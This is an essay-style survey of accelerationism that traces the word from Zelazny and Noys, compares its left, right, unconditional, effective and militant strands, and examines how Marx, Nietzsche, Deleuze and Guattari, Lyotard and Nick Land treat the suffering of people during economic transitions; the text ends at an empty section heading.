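# Accelerationism, left and right, and the suffering of people during transition

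## What does "accelerationism" mean?

Accelerationism is a family of political ideas which hold that people should intensify the forces driving capitalist modernity rather than resist them. Those forces are roughly markets, technology, and the constant upheaval they cause together. Accelerationists agree on little else. Some want to free capitalism from governments, while others want to use what capitalism has built to get beyond it. A violent fringe of the far right uses the word for attacks meant to bring society down. Accelerationists also disagree about whether anyone owes anything to the people who lose their work, homes or lives during the change.

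Definitions of "accelerationism" hardly overlap. The cultural critic Steven Shaviro writes in *No Speed Limit* (2015) that the word seems to mean something different to each person who uses it, and the blogger Xenogothic calls it "a promiscuous term" in *Nowhere Fast* (2023). Much of the confusion comes from the word's short and rather odd history.

### The history of the word

The American writer Roger Zelazny first used the word in his science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). Colonists from Earth rule a distant planet in the guise of Hindu gods and keep everyone else at the level of swords and ploughs. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the gods condemn ordinary people's attempts to advance technology as "Accelerationism" and crush them. The hero, Sam, is a member of the original crew who remains an Accelerationist, meaning that he wants to "spread scientific knowledge to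 everyone", as Danny Yee puts it in a 2001 review. The suffering in the story comes from holding technology back, since the rulers have spaceships and new bodies while the farmers go without. Accelerationists of several kinds still argue that delay also harms people.

The British theorist Benjamin Noys then coined the word a second time, in "Accelerationism", a post of 20 October 2008 on his blog, No Useless Leniency. He presented it as his own invention, unless someone had already proposed it without his knowledge. In the preface to *Malign Velocities* (2014), his book on the subject, he admitted that the term occurs in Zelazny's novel, which he had read: "The unconscious, as usual, works in mysterious ways."

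Noys meant something very different from Sam's programme. He was answering another blog, Splintering Bone Ashes, which had toyed with speeding up the turnover of fashion "to a point of irredeemable collapse" in an argument about pop music. Noys saw a political strategy in this and traced it back through the playwright Bertolt Brecht to Marx. If capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, the reasoning went, then "the necessity is to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". He called this an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the French name for the strategy of letting or making conditions deteriorate so that people revolt. Whether accelerationists want things to get worse is disputed, and many of them deny it.

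Noys used the word as a criticism from the start. In the same post he sided with the German critic Walter Benjamin, who suggested that revolutions might be the moment when humanity reaches for the emergency brake. In a 2010 essay, *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis*, which Eurozine republished, he called the trust that history is on our side a remnant of religious providence. While writing a thesis in the early 1990s, he had come across the work of Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, and had named it "Deleuzian Thatcherism", after the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the British prime minister. That name did not catch on, but "accelerationism" did, even before Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* came out in September 2010. In June of that year, the blog Marginal Utility (2010) recommended it as a useful term for a variant of the old Marxist idea of heightening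 the contradictions.

In May 2013 two young theorists in Britain, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, claimed the insult for the left in their *#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. Williams also criticized Land in an essay for e-flux, an art and theory journal, arguing that "capital alone will not deliver" a truly new kind of society. Relations between the camps were friendlier than the polemics suggest, and in *Malign Velocities* Noys thanks Srnicek and Williams for sharing their drafts "with an enemy". Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, describes accelerationism as a name that Noys gave critically and others then took up with approval. By 2016 the American media scholar Fred Turner was able to review several books on it, for and against, in *On Accelerationism*.

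Writers usually count three waves of accelerationism. In the years after the uprising of May 1968 in France, Deleuze and Félix Guattari (*Anti-Oedipus*, 1972), Jean-François Lyotard (*Libidinal Economy*, 1974) and, with reservations, Jean Baudrillard (*Symbolic Exchange and Death*, 1976) asked whether the way out of capitalism might be to push further into it. The second wave centred on Warwick, where Land and the cyberfeminist theorist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) in 1995. Its members mixed French theory with science fiction, dance music and the occult, and according to Spike Art Magazine they eventually used "a lot of amphetamines". The third wave, the hopeful left revival of the 2010s, grew out of blogs whose writers wondered how capitalism could keep speeding up while wages and culture stood still. *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, by the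 blogger roselyddon, quotes a 2014 anthology whose editors wanted to side with "the emancipatory dynamic that broke the chains of feudalism".

The French writers never called their work accelerationist, and Land did not use the term for his own philosophy in the 1990s. He has since accepted it, and he published *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* in 2017.

### Five current uses

Five meanings are in circulation today, and they differ most over what exactly ought to go faster.

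| Use | Who holds it | What should speed up | What they hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right accelerationism | Nick Land and readers of his later work | Capitalism itself, free of political restraint | Runaway technological growth, up to machine intelligence that leaves humanity behind |
| Left accelerationism | Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams and their circle | Technology, beyond what capitalism allows and under collective control | Postcapitalism: an economic order that comes after capitalism and keeps its productive technology |
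| Unconditional accelerationism | A loose group of bloggers | Nothing on purpose, since the process speeds up by itself and no politics can steer it | No programme; some speak of becoming worthy of the process |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Pseudonymous Twitter users from 2022, then investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan | Artificial intelligence and market competition | An end to poverty, war and climate change, and the spread of consciousness through the universe |
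| Militant accelerationism | Neo-Nazis and other white supremacists | Racial conflict and social breakdown, through violence | A white ethnostate built on the ruins |

The unconditional strand is the hardest to place because it offers no advice. Its adherents use the term "anti-praxis" for their refusal to believe that political action can direct the process. In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, Xenogothic objects that readers keep mistaking this for Land's advice to do nothing, and points instead to Deleuze's phrase "make yourself worthy of the process". The mistake is partly understandable, since it is hard to say what someone who followed Deleuze's phrase would do differently in practice.

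Only the last two uses have reached the general public. In August 2024 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security agency ASIO, raised the national terrorism threat level partly because of "accelerationists", whom he described as white supremacists who want the present world to fall. By then some of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley had been calling themselves accelerationists for a year or more. The philosopher Vincent Lê recounts the episode in *The no-human future*, an essay for Aeon (June 2026), and writes that both camps "have it wrong". Lê sees the militant version as an old strategy with a newer name. The Order, an American group, was already trying to start a race war in the 1980s. Supporters of e/acc promise that machines will serve us, but Lê argues that accelerationism began with Land's "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", in which the rise of machine intelligence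 is welcome because it shows people how little the universe revolves around them.

This is a persuasive reading of Land but a weaker account of what the word means. Zelazny's rebels wanted to share knowledge, Noys was describing a strand of French theory as well as Land, and Land came late to the label, so which version is "original" depends on whether one traces the word or Land's ideas. E/acc is also more than a misunderstanding, because its founders borrowed from Land and kept his picture of a self-propelling technological economy, but reversed his judgement of what it does for human beings. Andreessen has written that this economy "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

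In November 2025, Noys wrote a preface to a new edition of his book, published as *The Corpse of Accelerationism*. He thinks the movement has gone the way of Italian Futurism, the art movement of the 1910s that worshipped speed and burned itself out, and that few people in left-wing debate still claim the name. But he thinks accelerationism still matters because the questions about machines that replace people, and about who controls them, have become more pressing. He sees right accelerationism persisting among far-right attackers and in the upper levels of the corporate world, where the word survives. He blames the left's failure on a lack of critical thought about technology, and says its shift from fearing machines to loving them was "largely just an inversion".

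This diagnosis depends partly on a definition that has changed. In 2008 Noys used "accelerationism" to mean a wish to push capitalism to the point of breakdown. By 2025 he defined it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought in order to break through to a postcapitalist future, which describes Srnicek and Williams well but hardly describes Land. By that definition, it is mainly the left strand that has died. The movement may be in poor shape intellectually, but it is not obscure, since investors and heads of security agencies now use its language.

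### Feedback and loosened ties

Positive feedback is one of two ideas that recur in nearly all of this writing. It is a process whose output strengthens its own cause, so that it keeps growing instead of settling. When a microphone is close to the loudspeaker it feeds, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier enlarges it, the loudspeaker plays it back, and the microphone picks up the louder hum, until in a moment the room fills with a howl. This happens only if each trip round the circuit strengthens the sound. Fifty trips make the sound about 117 times as strong if each multiplies it by 1.1, but leave only about 0.5% of it if each multiplies it by 0.9. A thermostat works the opposite way, cutting the heating as the room warms so that the temperature settles.

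Land sees capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which "commercialization and industrialization mutually excite each other in a runaway process". Sales pay for machines, machines make goods cheaper, cheaper goods find more buyers, and the extra sales pay for better machines. The process resembles the howl that builds when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, though the comparison doesn't prove the claim. The amplifier's power limits the howl, and a singer can stop it by moving the microphone away from the loudspeaker. Accelerationists disagree about whether the economy has a comparable limit and whether anyone can stop the process.

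The other idea comes from Deleuze and Guattari. Deterritorialization is the loosening of fixed social ties and roles, and reterritorialization is their re-fixing in new forms. In an old farming village, for example, the harvest, the church calendar and the family settle what people eat, when, and who sits where. Wages, refrigerators and supermarkets loosen all of that, until someone can eat noodles alone at midnight in a city where nobody knows their parents. Then the supermarket starts selling a "traditional family recipe" in a box for four, and its advertisements promote the family Sunday lunch, a custom its own opening hours helped to weaken. Shaviro quotes Deleuze and Guattari's description of capitalism as a "twofold movement", in which the loosened flows undergo a "violent and artificial reterritorialization". Land keeps the loosening and largely drops the re-fixing, which is one reason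 why the process he describes never reaches a stable state.

The same loosening can free a daughter who did not want to marry the neighbour's son and leave her grandfather eating by himself.

### Harm on the way

Transitional harm is suffering that falls on people while one social order gives way to another. A hand weaver loses a trade when a mill opens, and the transition lasts until the mill's cheap cloth and steady wages reach the weaver's grandchildren. The definition excludes harm the old order was already doing and harm the new one continues to do once established, such as exposing workers to mill dust. People living through a change can seldom make this distinction, because they cannot know whether the transition is over. In *If Nature Is Unjust* (2026), Adam DJ Brett asks who "actually absorbs the speed that accelerationism keeps celebrating".

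Accelerationists and their critics take four attitudes to such harm. A person may seek it as a means. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 wrote in his manifesto that gradual change would never bring victory, so society had to be destabilised. A person may accept harm as a side effect. In Shaviro's reading, Marx hates the misery that capitalism causes but will not give up its machines to end it. Harm may also count for nothing either way. Land describes capital as a process that grows in order to grow and has only a "temporary host" in mankind, and this description gives ruined lives no weight. Finally, a person may try to prevent harm. Srnicek and Williams demand a basic income along with full automation, so that people who lose their jobs to machines can still support themselves.

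These attitudes do not line up neatly with left and right, and a writer can shift between two of them within a page. They differ in how they would respond if the change could come without pain. The Christchurch killer's plan would fail, because it relied on fear and hatred to bring about the change. Someone who merely accepts the harm would be relieved. Land's account would stay the same. Srnicek and Williams would have what they asked for, and the argument with them would be about whether a painless transition is possible, how much delay it would be worth, and who should pay for it.

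## Where does the idea of going through capitalism come from?

The idea that the way out of capitalism is through it comes mainly from Karl Marx, who changed his mind about how many people had to go through it. Later accelerationists drew on a few of his pages, a notebook entry by the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, and two French books of the 1970s. These writers differ greatly in how they discuss the people who suffer during the transition, and some barely mention them.

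### Free trade and the weavers

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain. The manufacturers who had campaigned for repeal promised workers cheap bread. Marx, in *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech to the Democratic Association of Brussels on 9 January 1848, called the promise worthless. Labour is a commodity like any other, he argued, and competition pushes its price down towards the cost of keeping a worker alive. If bread gets cheaper, wages will follow. (British wages rose over the rest of the century, so this part of the speech has aged badly.)

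His main target was John Bowring, a free-trade politician. In 1835 Bowring had described to the House of Commons the 50,000 handloom weavers of London, whom the power loom had brought close to starvation. He also described the weavers of Dacca, now Dhaka in Bangladesh, who had made world-famous fine muslins until they lost their customers to cheap English cloth. Many died of hunger, and most of the others went to work on the land. But Bowring called all this "temporary suffering" that came with the transition to better machines, and said that the nation could not advance without some individual evil.

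Marx accepted Bowring's facts but attacked the word "temporary". He said the transition had led most of these weavers from life to death and the rest from a better condition to a worse one, and that a machine might do the same to any manual trade. In Marx's summary, Bowring was telling the dying that they could go with an easy conscience, because their class would always be numerous enough for capital to use.

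This remains one of the best replies to people who dismiss transitional harm. England eventually got past the misery of handloom weaving, but some weavers died of it before then.

Yet Marx ultimately favored free trade. He thought tariffs merely help a country build up large industry, which then depends on the world market anyway. He considered protection conservative and supported free trade because it was destructive. In his view, free trade "hastens the social revolution" by dissolving old nations and driving workers and owners into open conflict. He also expected it to help workers recognize their real enemy, which tariffs hid by giving them something else to blame for the price of bread.

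Critics read this as *politique du pire*, the idea that worse is better, and they are partly right. But Marx told his audience that the growth of capital was the most favourable condition a worker could hope for under capitalism, because workers suffer first when industry stagnates. He believed that workers would be ruined either way, and he preferred the path on which he expected their suffering to end sooner. His vote for free trade is therefore justified only if the revolution comes, and the speech contains little argument that it will. Bret Benjamin's *Reflections on Marx's 'Speech on the Question of Free Trade'* suggests that the last paragraph would work better as the thesis of the *Communist Manifesto*, which Marx was writing at about the same time, than as the conclusion of this speech.

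The one clear gain for living workers that Marx mentions is the Ten Hours Bill, which cut the mill day from twelve hours to ten. Workers had been demanding it for thirty years. After the repeal of the Corn Laws, the angry landlords took revenge on the manufacturers by helping workers to pass it. The bill restrained capital, and it passed without any prior collapse.

### India: ruin as the tool of history

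Five years later Marx returned to the weavers of Dacca in *The British Rule in India*, an article for the *New-York Daily Tribune* dated 10 June 1853. He reported that the city's population had fallen from 150,000 to 20,000, while British muslin exports to India had grown from barely a million yards in 1824 to more than 64 million in 1837. He wrote that English steam and free trade had also destroyed the villages in which families spun, wove and farmed under one roof, and that Indians had lost their old world without gaining a new one.

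Up to this point Marx is as indignant as he was in the Brussels speech. But he then writes that these villages, however sickening their destruction, had been the foundation of despotism, with their castes, their slavery and their indifference to what happened elsewhere. England had acted from "the vilest interests", but he thought what mattered was whether mankind could fulfil its destiny without a social revolution in Asia. If it could not, then England, whatever its crimes, had been "the unconscious tool of history" in bringing that revolution about.

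Marx closes with four lines from Goethe's poem "An Suleika", in which thousands of rosebuds must perish in the fire to fill one small bottle of perfume for the poet's beloved. The poet asks why such torment should trouble us when it increases our pleasure, and recalls that Timur, the Central Asian conqueror, consumed countless souls. The verse is a strange one to set beside starving weavers, because the "us" who enjoy the perfume are not the roses. In 1848 Marx had mocked Bowring for comforting the dying with the future of their class, but here he offers much the same comfort on a grander scale.

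Marx's later article *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, written that July, is more careful about who gains. It gives England a "double mission", to destroy the old society and to lay the material foundations of a new one. Marx expected most from railways. He reports that in one year grain sold for six to eight shillings a quarter in Khandesh, while in Poona it cost more than eight times as much and people were starving in the streets, because carts could not get through on the clay roads. The slow arrival of railways was a cause of death in Poona, and deaths caused by delay are still the strongest kind of argument for speed.

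But Marx thought Indians would benefit from the railways only after British workers had taken power in Britain, or after Indians had grown strong enough to throw off English rule. The weavers' ruin therefore guaranteed them nothing, and whether their descendants gained from it would depend on politics. Until a social revolution brought the modern powers of production under common control, he wrote, human progress would resemble a pagan idol that drinks nectar only from the skulls of the slain.

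In these articles, Marx accepts the harm as the side effect of a necessary change. His claim that it was necessary is the weak point. He wrote that Indian society had "no history at all", only a succession of conquerors, so he could not picture it changing unless outsiders broke it. If India could have obtained railways and ended caste another way, progress did not require the suffering.

### Russia: can a country skip the stage?

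In February 1881, the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked Marx whether he agreed that every country must pass through every phase of capitalism (*Letter from Vera Zasulich to Marx*). Many Russian peasants still lived in village communes that held land in common and periodically redistributed it, but Russian followers of Marx were saying that the commune was historically bound to disappear. Zasulich called the question a matter of life and death for her party. If the commune could develop into socialism, she wrote, revolutionaries should devote all their strength to saving it. If not, they could only calculate how many decades it would take for the peasants to lose their land, and how many centuries for Russian capitalism to catch up with the West.

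Marx wrote several drafts of *The reply to Zasulich* and sent a short answer. In it he states that he had "expressly restricted" the historical inevitability of the transition to capitalism to Western Europe. *Capital* offered no reasons for or against the survival of the Russian commune, but his study of the sources had convinced him that it could be the fulcrum of Russia's regeneration if the pressures destroying it were removed first.

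In *The 'First' Draft*, Marx argues that the Russian commune can take over the achievements of capitalism without going through its "frightful vicissitudes", because the two exist at the same time. He points out that Russia did not have to repeat the West's long development of mechanical industry before it could use steamships and railways, and that Russian businessmen had imported in a moment the whole system of banks and credit companies that the West had taken centuries to build. In his view, machines could arrive the same way, and peasants who already mowed their common meadows together could learn to work the machines together.

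Marx had already warned in *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otyecestvenniye Zapisky* (1877) that if Russia continued on the course it had followed since 1861, when the tsar freed the serfs, it would lose "the finest chance ever offered by history to a nation". His view of India had changed as well. *The Third Draft* describes the English suppression of communal landownership there as nothing but vandalism, which pushed the people backwards.

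Marx in old age still saw capitalism as a stage on the way to communism. Musto, in *Marx's Theory of the Dialectical Function of Capitalism*, finds the conviction that communism needs the prior growth of capitalism throughout his work, and the Russian exception fits it. Russia could borrow the steam engine because England had already gone through the misery of developing it. On this view capitalism has to happen somewhere, but people elsewhere need not suffer it again. Marx did not promise that Russia's escape would be easy. In the draft he describes taxes, usurers and landlords as draining the commune's life, and he thought at one point that only a general uprising could end its isolation. No Russian government ever gave the commune the conditions he asked for.

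### The "Fragment on Machines"

The passage left accelerationists like best is the "Fragment on Machines" in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks Marx filled during the economic crisis of 1857–58. In it, Marx argues that capitalism will undermine itself through its own technology. The notebooks were not published until 1939–41, in Moscow, and were translated into French in 1967 and English in 1973.

The argument starts with Marx's explanation in *The Fragment on Machines* that employers bring in machinery to get more unpaid time out of workers, not to make the work lighter. Suppose a worker labours for twelve hours a day, and producing the food, clothes and shelter the worker needs takes six. The other six hours are surplus labour, which is the source of the employer's profit. If better machines halve the time it takes to produce those necessities, the worker's keep takes only three hours, and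 nine are left for the employer.

As machinery spreads, it changes what the worker does. A handloom weaver guides the tool with skill and strength, but in an automatic mill the machine does the skilled work and the worker stands beside it as a "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less and less on hours worked and more on the state of science and how well industry applies it. Marx calls this shared knowledge the "general intellect".

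Capital, however, still measures wealth in hours of labour, because it depends on surplus hours. It therefore reduces labour time to a minimum while keeping it as the only measure and source of wealth. Marx thought this "moving contradiction" would end the system. Once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, labour time can no longer be its measure, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". Machines would then leave people with free time, which he regarded as the true measure of wealth, for art, science and their own development.

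Marx also argues in the Fragment that machines would still be useful if they stopped being capital, just as gold would still be gold if nobody used it as money. But workers must take possession of their own surplus labour to gain the free time that machines make possible. Until they do, Marx expects machinery to make their lives worse. It robs work of its independence and interest, and devalues the skill of anyone it replaces, which he gives as the reason why workers fought against machines. In its most developed form, it makes them work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Capital shortens the labour that each product needs "quite unintentionally", and the benefit goes to workers who have already freed themselves, so the hand weaver gets none of it.

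Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, rejects every step of the argument for breakdown. He objects that capitalists do not replace labour without limit, because they buy a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. If a machine makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds a ten-thousandth of its price to the cost of each. If that share is 60 pence, and the machine saves an hour of work paid at 50 pence on each piece, the employer will keep the worker, however dreary the work is. Heinrich's main objection is that, in Marx's mature theory, the value of a product comes from all the labour that society normally needs to make it, including the labour that went into the machines. Value was never measured only by the hours of the person operating the machine, so reducing those hours does not abolish value.

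Heinrich also explains why Marx believed such a weak argument. Marx was writing in a hurry because he thought the first great crisis of the world market was bringing the revolution. The crisis soon ended and capitalism came out of it stronger. In *Capital*, ten years later, Marx treats the contradiction as only a riddle with an easy solution. Employers care about how much surplus they can get from a product, not how much value it contains, and machinery can raise the surplus while lowering the price.

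If Heinrich is right, and his logic seems sound, nobody can justify the suffering that machines cause by pointing to a collapse that machines will bring about. His criticism doesn't refute the idea that machinery could give everyone more free time, but people would have to win that time for themselves, as English workers won the ten-hour day.

### Nietzsche's levelling and "accelerate the process"

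The word "accelerate" came into this tradition from Nietzsche, who despised socialism. In a note of autumn 1887, which his editors later printed in *The Will to Power*, he observed that Europeans were becoming smaller and more alike. He called this levelling a great process that nobody could obstruct, and wrote that one should even hasten it. He hoped for a stronger, sovereign kind of human being to rise above the levelled mass, rather than for the mass to be happy, and he thought that serving this higher type would justify the mass.

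In the note, most people are to become diminished and useful, and he welcomes this as a means to something finer that they will not share. This is a different harm from hunger or the deaths of weavers. Even at his harshest, in the India article, Marx meant the gain to go to mankind in general.

In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari adopted Nietzsche's verb "accelerate" but not his idea of a sovereign caste. In a passage Noys quotes at length, they ask which path is revolutionary. Samir Amin, an Egyptian-French economist, had advised Third World countries to withdraw from the world market, which Deleuze and Guattari call "a curious revival of the fascist 'economic solution'". They ask whether the revolutionary path might instead lead further into the movement of the market and into deterritorialization, the loosening of fixed ties and roles. Perhaps the flows are not yet loose enough, they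 suggest, and one should go further into the process instead of withdrawing from it, and "accelerate the process", as Nietzsche put it, for "we haven't seen anything yet".

By "process", Nietzsche meant the levelling of people, but Deleuze and Guattari mean the market's dissolving effect, pushed further than capitalism could survive. Their passage is hesitant, full of question marks and the word "perhaps", and Noys grants that it is one extreme moment in a book that offers other routes. He still finds the recommendation explicit enough, and points out that its aim was to melt capitalism down, not reinforce it.

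The book's dismissal of Amin is weak. His advice raised Zasulich's question again for a new set of countries, asking whether a poor society must go through the world market or can adopt the machines without the ruin. Marx struggled with this through several drafts, whereas Deleuze and Guattari settle it with the word "fascist". They say nothing in the passage about what the faster market would do to Amin's peasants. They are interested instead in the distress of the schizophrenic. In Noys's summary, they see the patient's breakdown as a failed attempt to break through the limits of capitalism, and contrast the "limp rag" in the asylum with the free-flowing "schizo" who might succeed. They at least admit that the attempt can destroy people, but they offer no advice about how to avoid it.

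### Did English workers enjoy their own destruction?

Lyotard, who had spent years as an activist on the revolutionary left, thought Deleuze and Guattari had not gone far enough, because they still believed in a desire that capitalism exploits from outside and that might one day break free of it. In *Libidinal Economy* he argued that no such innocent desire exists, and that people's longings are already those of capitalism. He wrote that the English poor who went into the mines and factories "enjoyed it" and had not been forced into it merely to survive, and he told his readers to "hang on tight and spit on me" for saying so. In his account they enjoyed the exhaustion, the wrecking of their bodies, the loss of their families and villages, and the new anonymity of the suburbs and the pubs.

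*Libidinal Economy* lost Lyotard most of his friends on the left, and he later called it his "evil book". It attacks left-wing intellectuals who feel sorry for workers and promise to restore their dignity. Lyotard thought that such people refuse to hear what workers want. That can be a fair complaint, and many people did leave villages for towns gladly. But he claims much more than this, and cites no testimony from miners or mill hands to support it.

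Noys objects that accelerationism turns labour into a site of "extreme and perverse enjoyment", or *jouissance*, a French term for enjoyment so intense that it is indistinguishable from pain. He argues that accelerationists want to get beyond labour, but because people must either work or endure unemployment, accelerationists end up inviting everyone to immerse themselves in labour and welcome it. He thinks this fails as politics, though it reveals how unbearable labour can be and that nobody has solved the problem.

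Another difficulty with Lyotard's claim is that no evidence could count against it. If pain is a form of enjoyment, then a worker who complains, drinks or goes on strike may be enjoying that too. The Brussels speech contains rare testimony from a worker, and it doesn't sound like enjoyment. The worker shouted at a free-trade meeting that if the landlords sold workers' bones, the manufacturers would buy them to grind into flour.

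Mark Fisher, the British cultural critic who organised a 2010 event on accelerationism in London, defended part of the passage. His essay *Terminator vs Avatar*, published in an Urbanomic anthology, begins by recalling that Lyotard's book drew little response, though it lost him many Marxist friends. Fisher then asks what is so scandalous about it, and who would really give up the anonymous suburbs and the pubs to go back to the mud of peasant life. He also suspects that the longing for a lost organic wholeness is itself a product sold under capitalism. His example is James Cameron's *Avatar*, an expensive, digitally made film about the beauty of living close to nature. Fisher devoted the last lecture he gave, in December 2016, to Lyotard's book. He told his students that its strong point was that we cannot retreat from capitalism to some untouched outside, so we have to go all the way through.

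Fisher's question is a good reply to the nostalgia in much left-wing writing, but it does little to defend Lyotard. Even if people today prefer their lives to a return to the village, that doesn't show that their ancestors enjoyed the transition or that it had to be so hard. Fisher also leaves only two options, going back or going through capitalism. Marx's drafts of his letter to Zasulich describe a third, in which people keep what they hold in common and bring in the machines.

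### What the later camps took, and what they dropped

Nick Land took most from the French books. He read "accelerate the process" as approval of the market's runaway growth, and he shares Lyotard's belief that there is no desire outside capital to appeal to. But he dropped the idea, found in both Marx and Deleuze and Guattari, that the purpose of going further into capitalism was to get out of it. Marx's reply to Bowring has no place in Land's philosophy either, because it assumes that a weaver's death matters.

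Srnicek and Williams looked back beyond the French thinkers to Marx, and cited a passage from Lenin in support. Their idea that machines built for profit can serve other ends, and that automation could give everyone free time, clearly draws on the Fragment. Unlike Marx when he voted for free trade, they rejected the hope that misery would take the place of politics. They gave less attention to Marx's articles on India and his Russian letters. A writer who wants the left to take over a global technological system has to ask who suffered in building it, and whether people in poorer countries should have to suffer again. Their 2013 manifesto discusses workers whom machines might free from their jobs much more than people who, like the weavers of Dacca, lose their jobs to machines on the other side of the world.

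## What does right accelerationism want?

Right accelerationists want to free capitalism from political restraint. Marx accepted the ruin of the weavers because he expected capitalism to end with workers owning the machines. Nick Land, who supplied most of the theory on the right, expects no such ending and thinks that whatever emerges from capitalism will not be human. His writing ranges from dense academic essays to something close to science fiction, and readers disagree about how literally to take it, but he has made the same fairly simple argument since the early 1990s.

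### A tool that becomes its own purpose

Land set out the argument most carefully in *Teleoplexy*, an essay first published in Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#* (2014). He begins with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a kind of detour. A fisherman who catches three fish a day with his hands may live on two for a while and use the spare time to make a net. He goes a little hungry, but afterwards he catches thirty a day. Land uses "acceleration" for the pattern this makes over time, in which saving and toolmaking are a single activity. Someone has to eat less before anyone can eat more, so the process requires people to make sacrifices from its first step.

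At first, a fisherman uses a net to catch fish. But he can sell his catch to buy a boat, use the boat to catch more fish and buy a second boat, and eventually fish in order to own boats. Land thinks the whole economy has reversed its means and ends in this way. "Means of production become the ends of production", he writes, and he coins the word "teleoplexy" for this reversal. He knows that critics of the modern world have long accused it of letting tools rule their owners. He accepts nearly all of their description but doesn't think it describes a mistake.

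The feedback between commerce and industry works the same way, since nothing outside the circuit determines when it has done enough. Land also believes that each round takes less time than the last. Land's *Meltdown* (1994) lists thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. These add up to one year, so infinitely many thresholds pass by 2012.

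Land's series reaches infinity at a particular date, 2012. Savings at a fixed interest rate never do, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. Land calls the event a "technocapital singularity", a point at which markets and machines improve each other too fast for any person or government to follow. It did not happen in 2012, and Land wrote blog posts against democracy that year. *Meltdown* is half fiction, so it would be unfair to hold him to the date, but the series shows the kind of growth he has in mind.

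People have a place in the circuit only because it cannot yet run without them to buy the goods, mind the machines and invent better ones. In *Meltdown*, Land writes that capital keeps its human features only "as a symptom of underdevelopment", and that man is something for it to overcome, "a problem, drag". He calls the governments and other authorities that try to keep people in charge the Human Security System, and he sides with whatever breaks it.

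### Welfare as a brake

Land associates the loosening he admires with "uncompensated capitalism", an adjective he takes from control engineering. The governor on a steam engine is a compensator. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, slowing it down. In *Teleoplexy* Land also counts central banking, the balance of power between states and "social justice", which he takes to mean making up for grievances, as compensators. Unemployment pay, factory inspection and strikes against dismissals belong there too, since each slows capitalism for the sake of the people it affects.

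Suppose a mill's owners reinvest their profits and the business grows by 10% a year. If parliament taxes those profits to support the weavers the mill has put out of work, and growth falls to 7%, then after fifty years the mill will be only about a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached. Someone who values nothing but the growth of the circuit will think this an enormous loss for the sake of keeping some weavers fed.

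The calculation, however, wrongly treats money paid to weavers as lost to the circuit. Weavers spend it on bread and cloth, and the commercial half of Land's circuit needs customers. Land makes a similar point in *Meltdown*, where he observes that capitalism encourages everyone to spend while holding down their wages, and calls the result schizophrenia. He does not go on to ask whether some restraints on capitalism keep it running, so that removing them could destroy it.

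In *Teleoplexy*, Nick Land concedes that explosions are "manifestly dangerous" to anyone who exists in history, but he sees regulation as a prison. By this reasoning, the English mill workers who campaigned for a ten-hour day were helping to maintain that prison. Land complains that the defenders of stability always get to speak first, and he attributes the question "Which kind of future do we want?" to them because it assumes that existing people are what matters.

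None of this means that Land wants people to suffer, though he plainly sees that they do. In *Meltdown* the "body count climbs" through a run of world wars, and *On Nick Land* (Wark, 2017) quotes a passage in which the labour market "blurs into a meat-grinder". He describes this suffering but never uses it as a reason for or against anything. Land's circuit gains nothing from pain as such, unlike the Christchurch killer's plan. "Intelligent infections tend their hosts", he writes, which suggests that capital will sustain people for as long as it depends on them.

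The process may produce comfort as easily as misery. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports Land's prediction that families will turn to robots to look after elderly relatives because human care would bankrupt them. Land's theory is compatible with these relatives being comfortable. But under it, harm to them could never count against growth, so nothing in the theory would require anyone to keep the robots running if they became unprofitable.

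### Why would anyone welcome a future without people?

Most writers who expect machines to replace us want to prevent it. Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, names two whose work Land drew on, the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and observes that Land took over their forecast while dropping the warning. (Le is the philosopher who later wrote the Aeon essay about Land, under the spelling Lê.)

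The reason goes back to Land's disagreement with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant taught that we know things only as they appear to human minds, never as they are in themselves. Land saw this as a kind of captivity, because if we can think about things only in our own terms, we never meet anything truly foreign. In Le's account, Land first looked to death for a reality that thought had not shaped, because nobody can experience being dead. He wanted philosophers to judge every theory by whether it admits that thought itself will end.

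In the early 1990s he found something more concrete. He thought that a machine much cleverer than us would think thoughts we cannot, and that capitalism was building one. In a 1992 essay he guessed that artificial intelligence might need a few more decades to overtake biological intelligence, an estimate that looks much more plausible now than it did then. He added that the road to thinking now passes through "a becoming inhuman of cognition".

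Le concludes that Land wants us to give ourselves up to the process precisely because it kills us. Land, then, counts the end of human thought as a gain, although the suffering that extinction would involve plays no part in his reasoning.

The most famous sentence in *Meltdown*, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", could mean that humanity dies out, or that our descendants survive in a form we would not recognise. The milder reading fits Land's descriptions of workers drifting towards "cyborg hybridization" and of young people in a ruined Los Angeles whose skin changes as they join themselves to machines. He never says which he means, though the first would involve billions of deaths.

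Ray Brassier, a former student of Land's who co-edited his collected writings, offers an alternative that Le describes at length. Brassier agrees that extinction ought to humble philosophers, but he does not think capitalism is needed to make the point, because astronomers already know that the sun will die. If he is right, people can be reminded that the universe does not revolve around them without losing protections such as pensions.

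### From women's revolt to the company-run state

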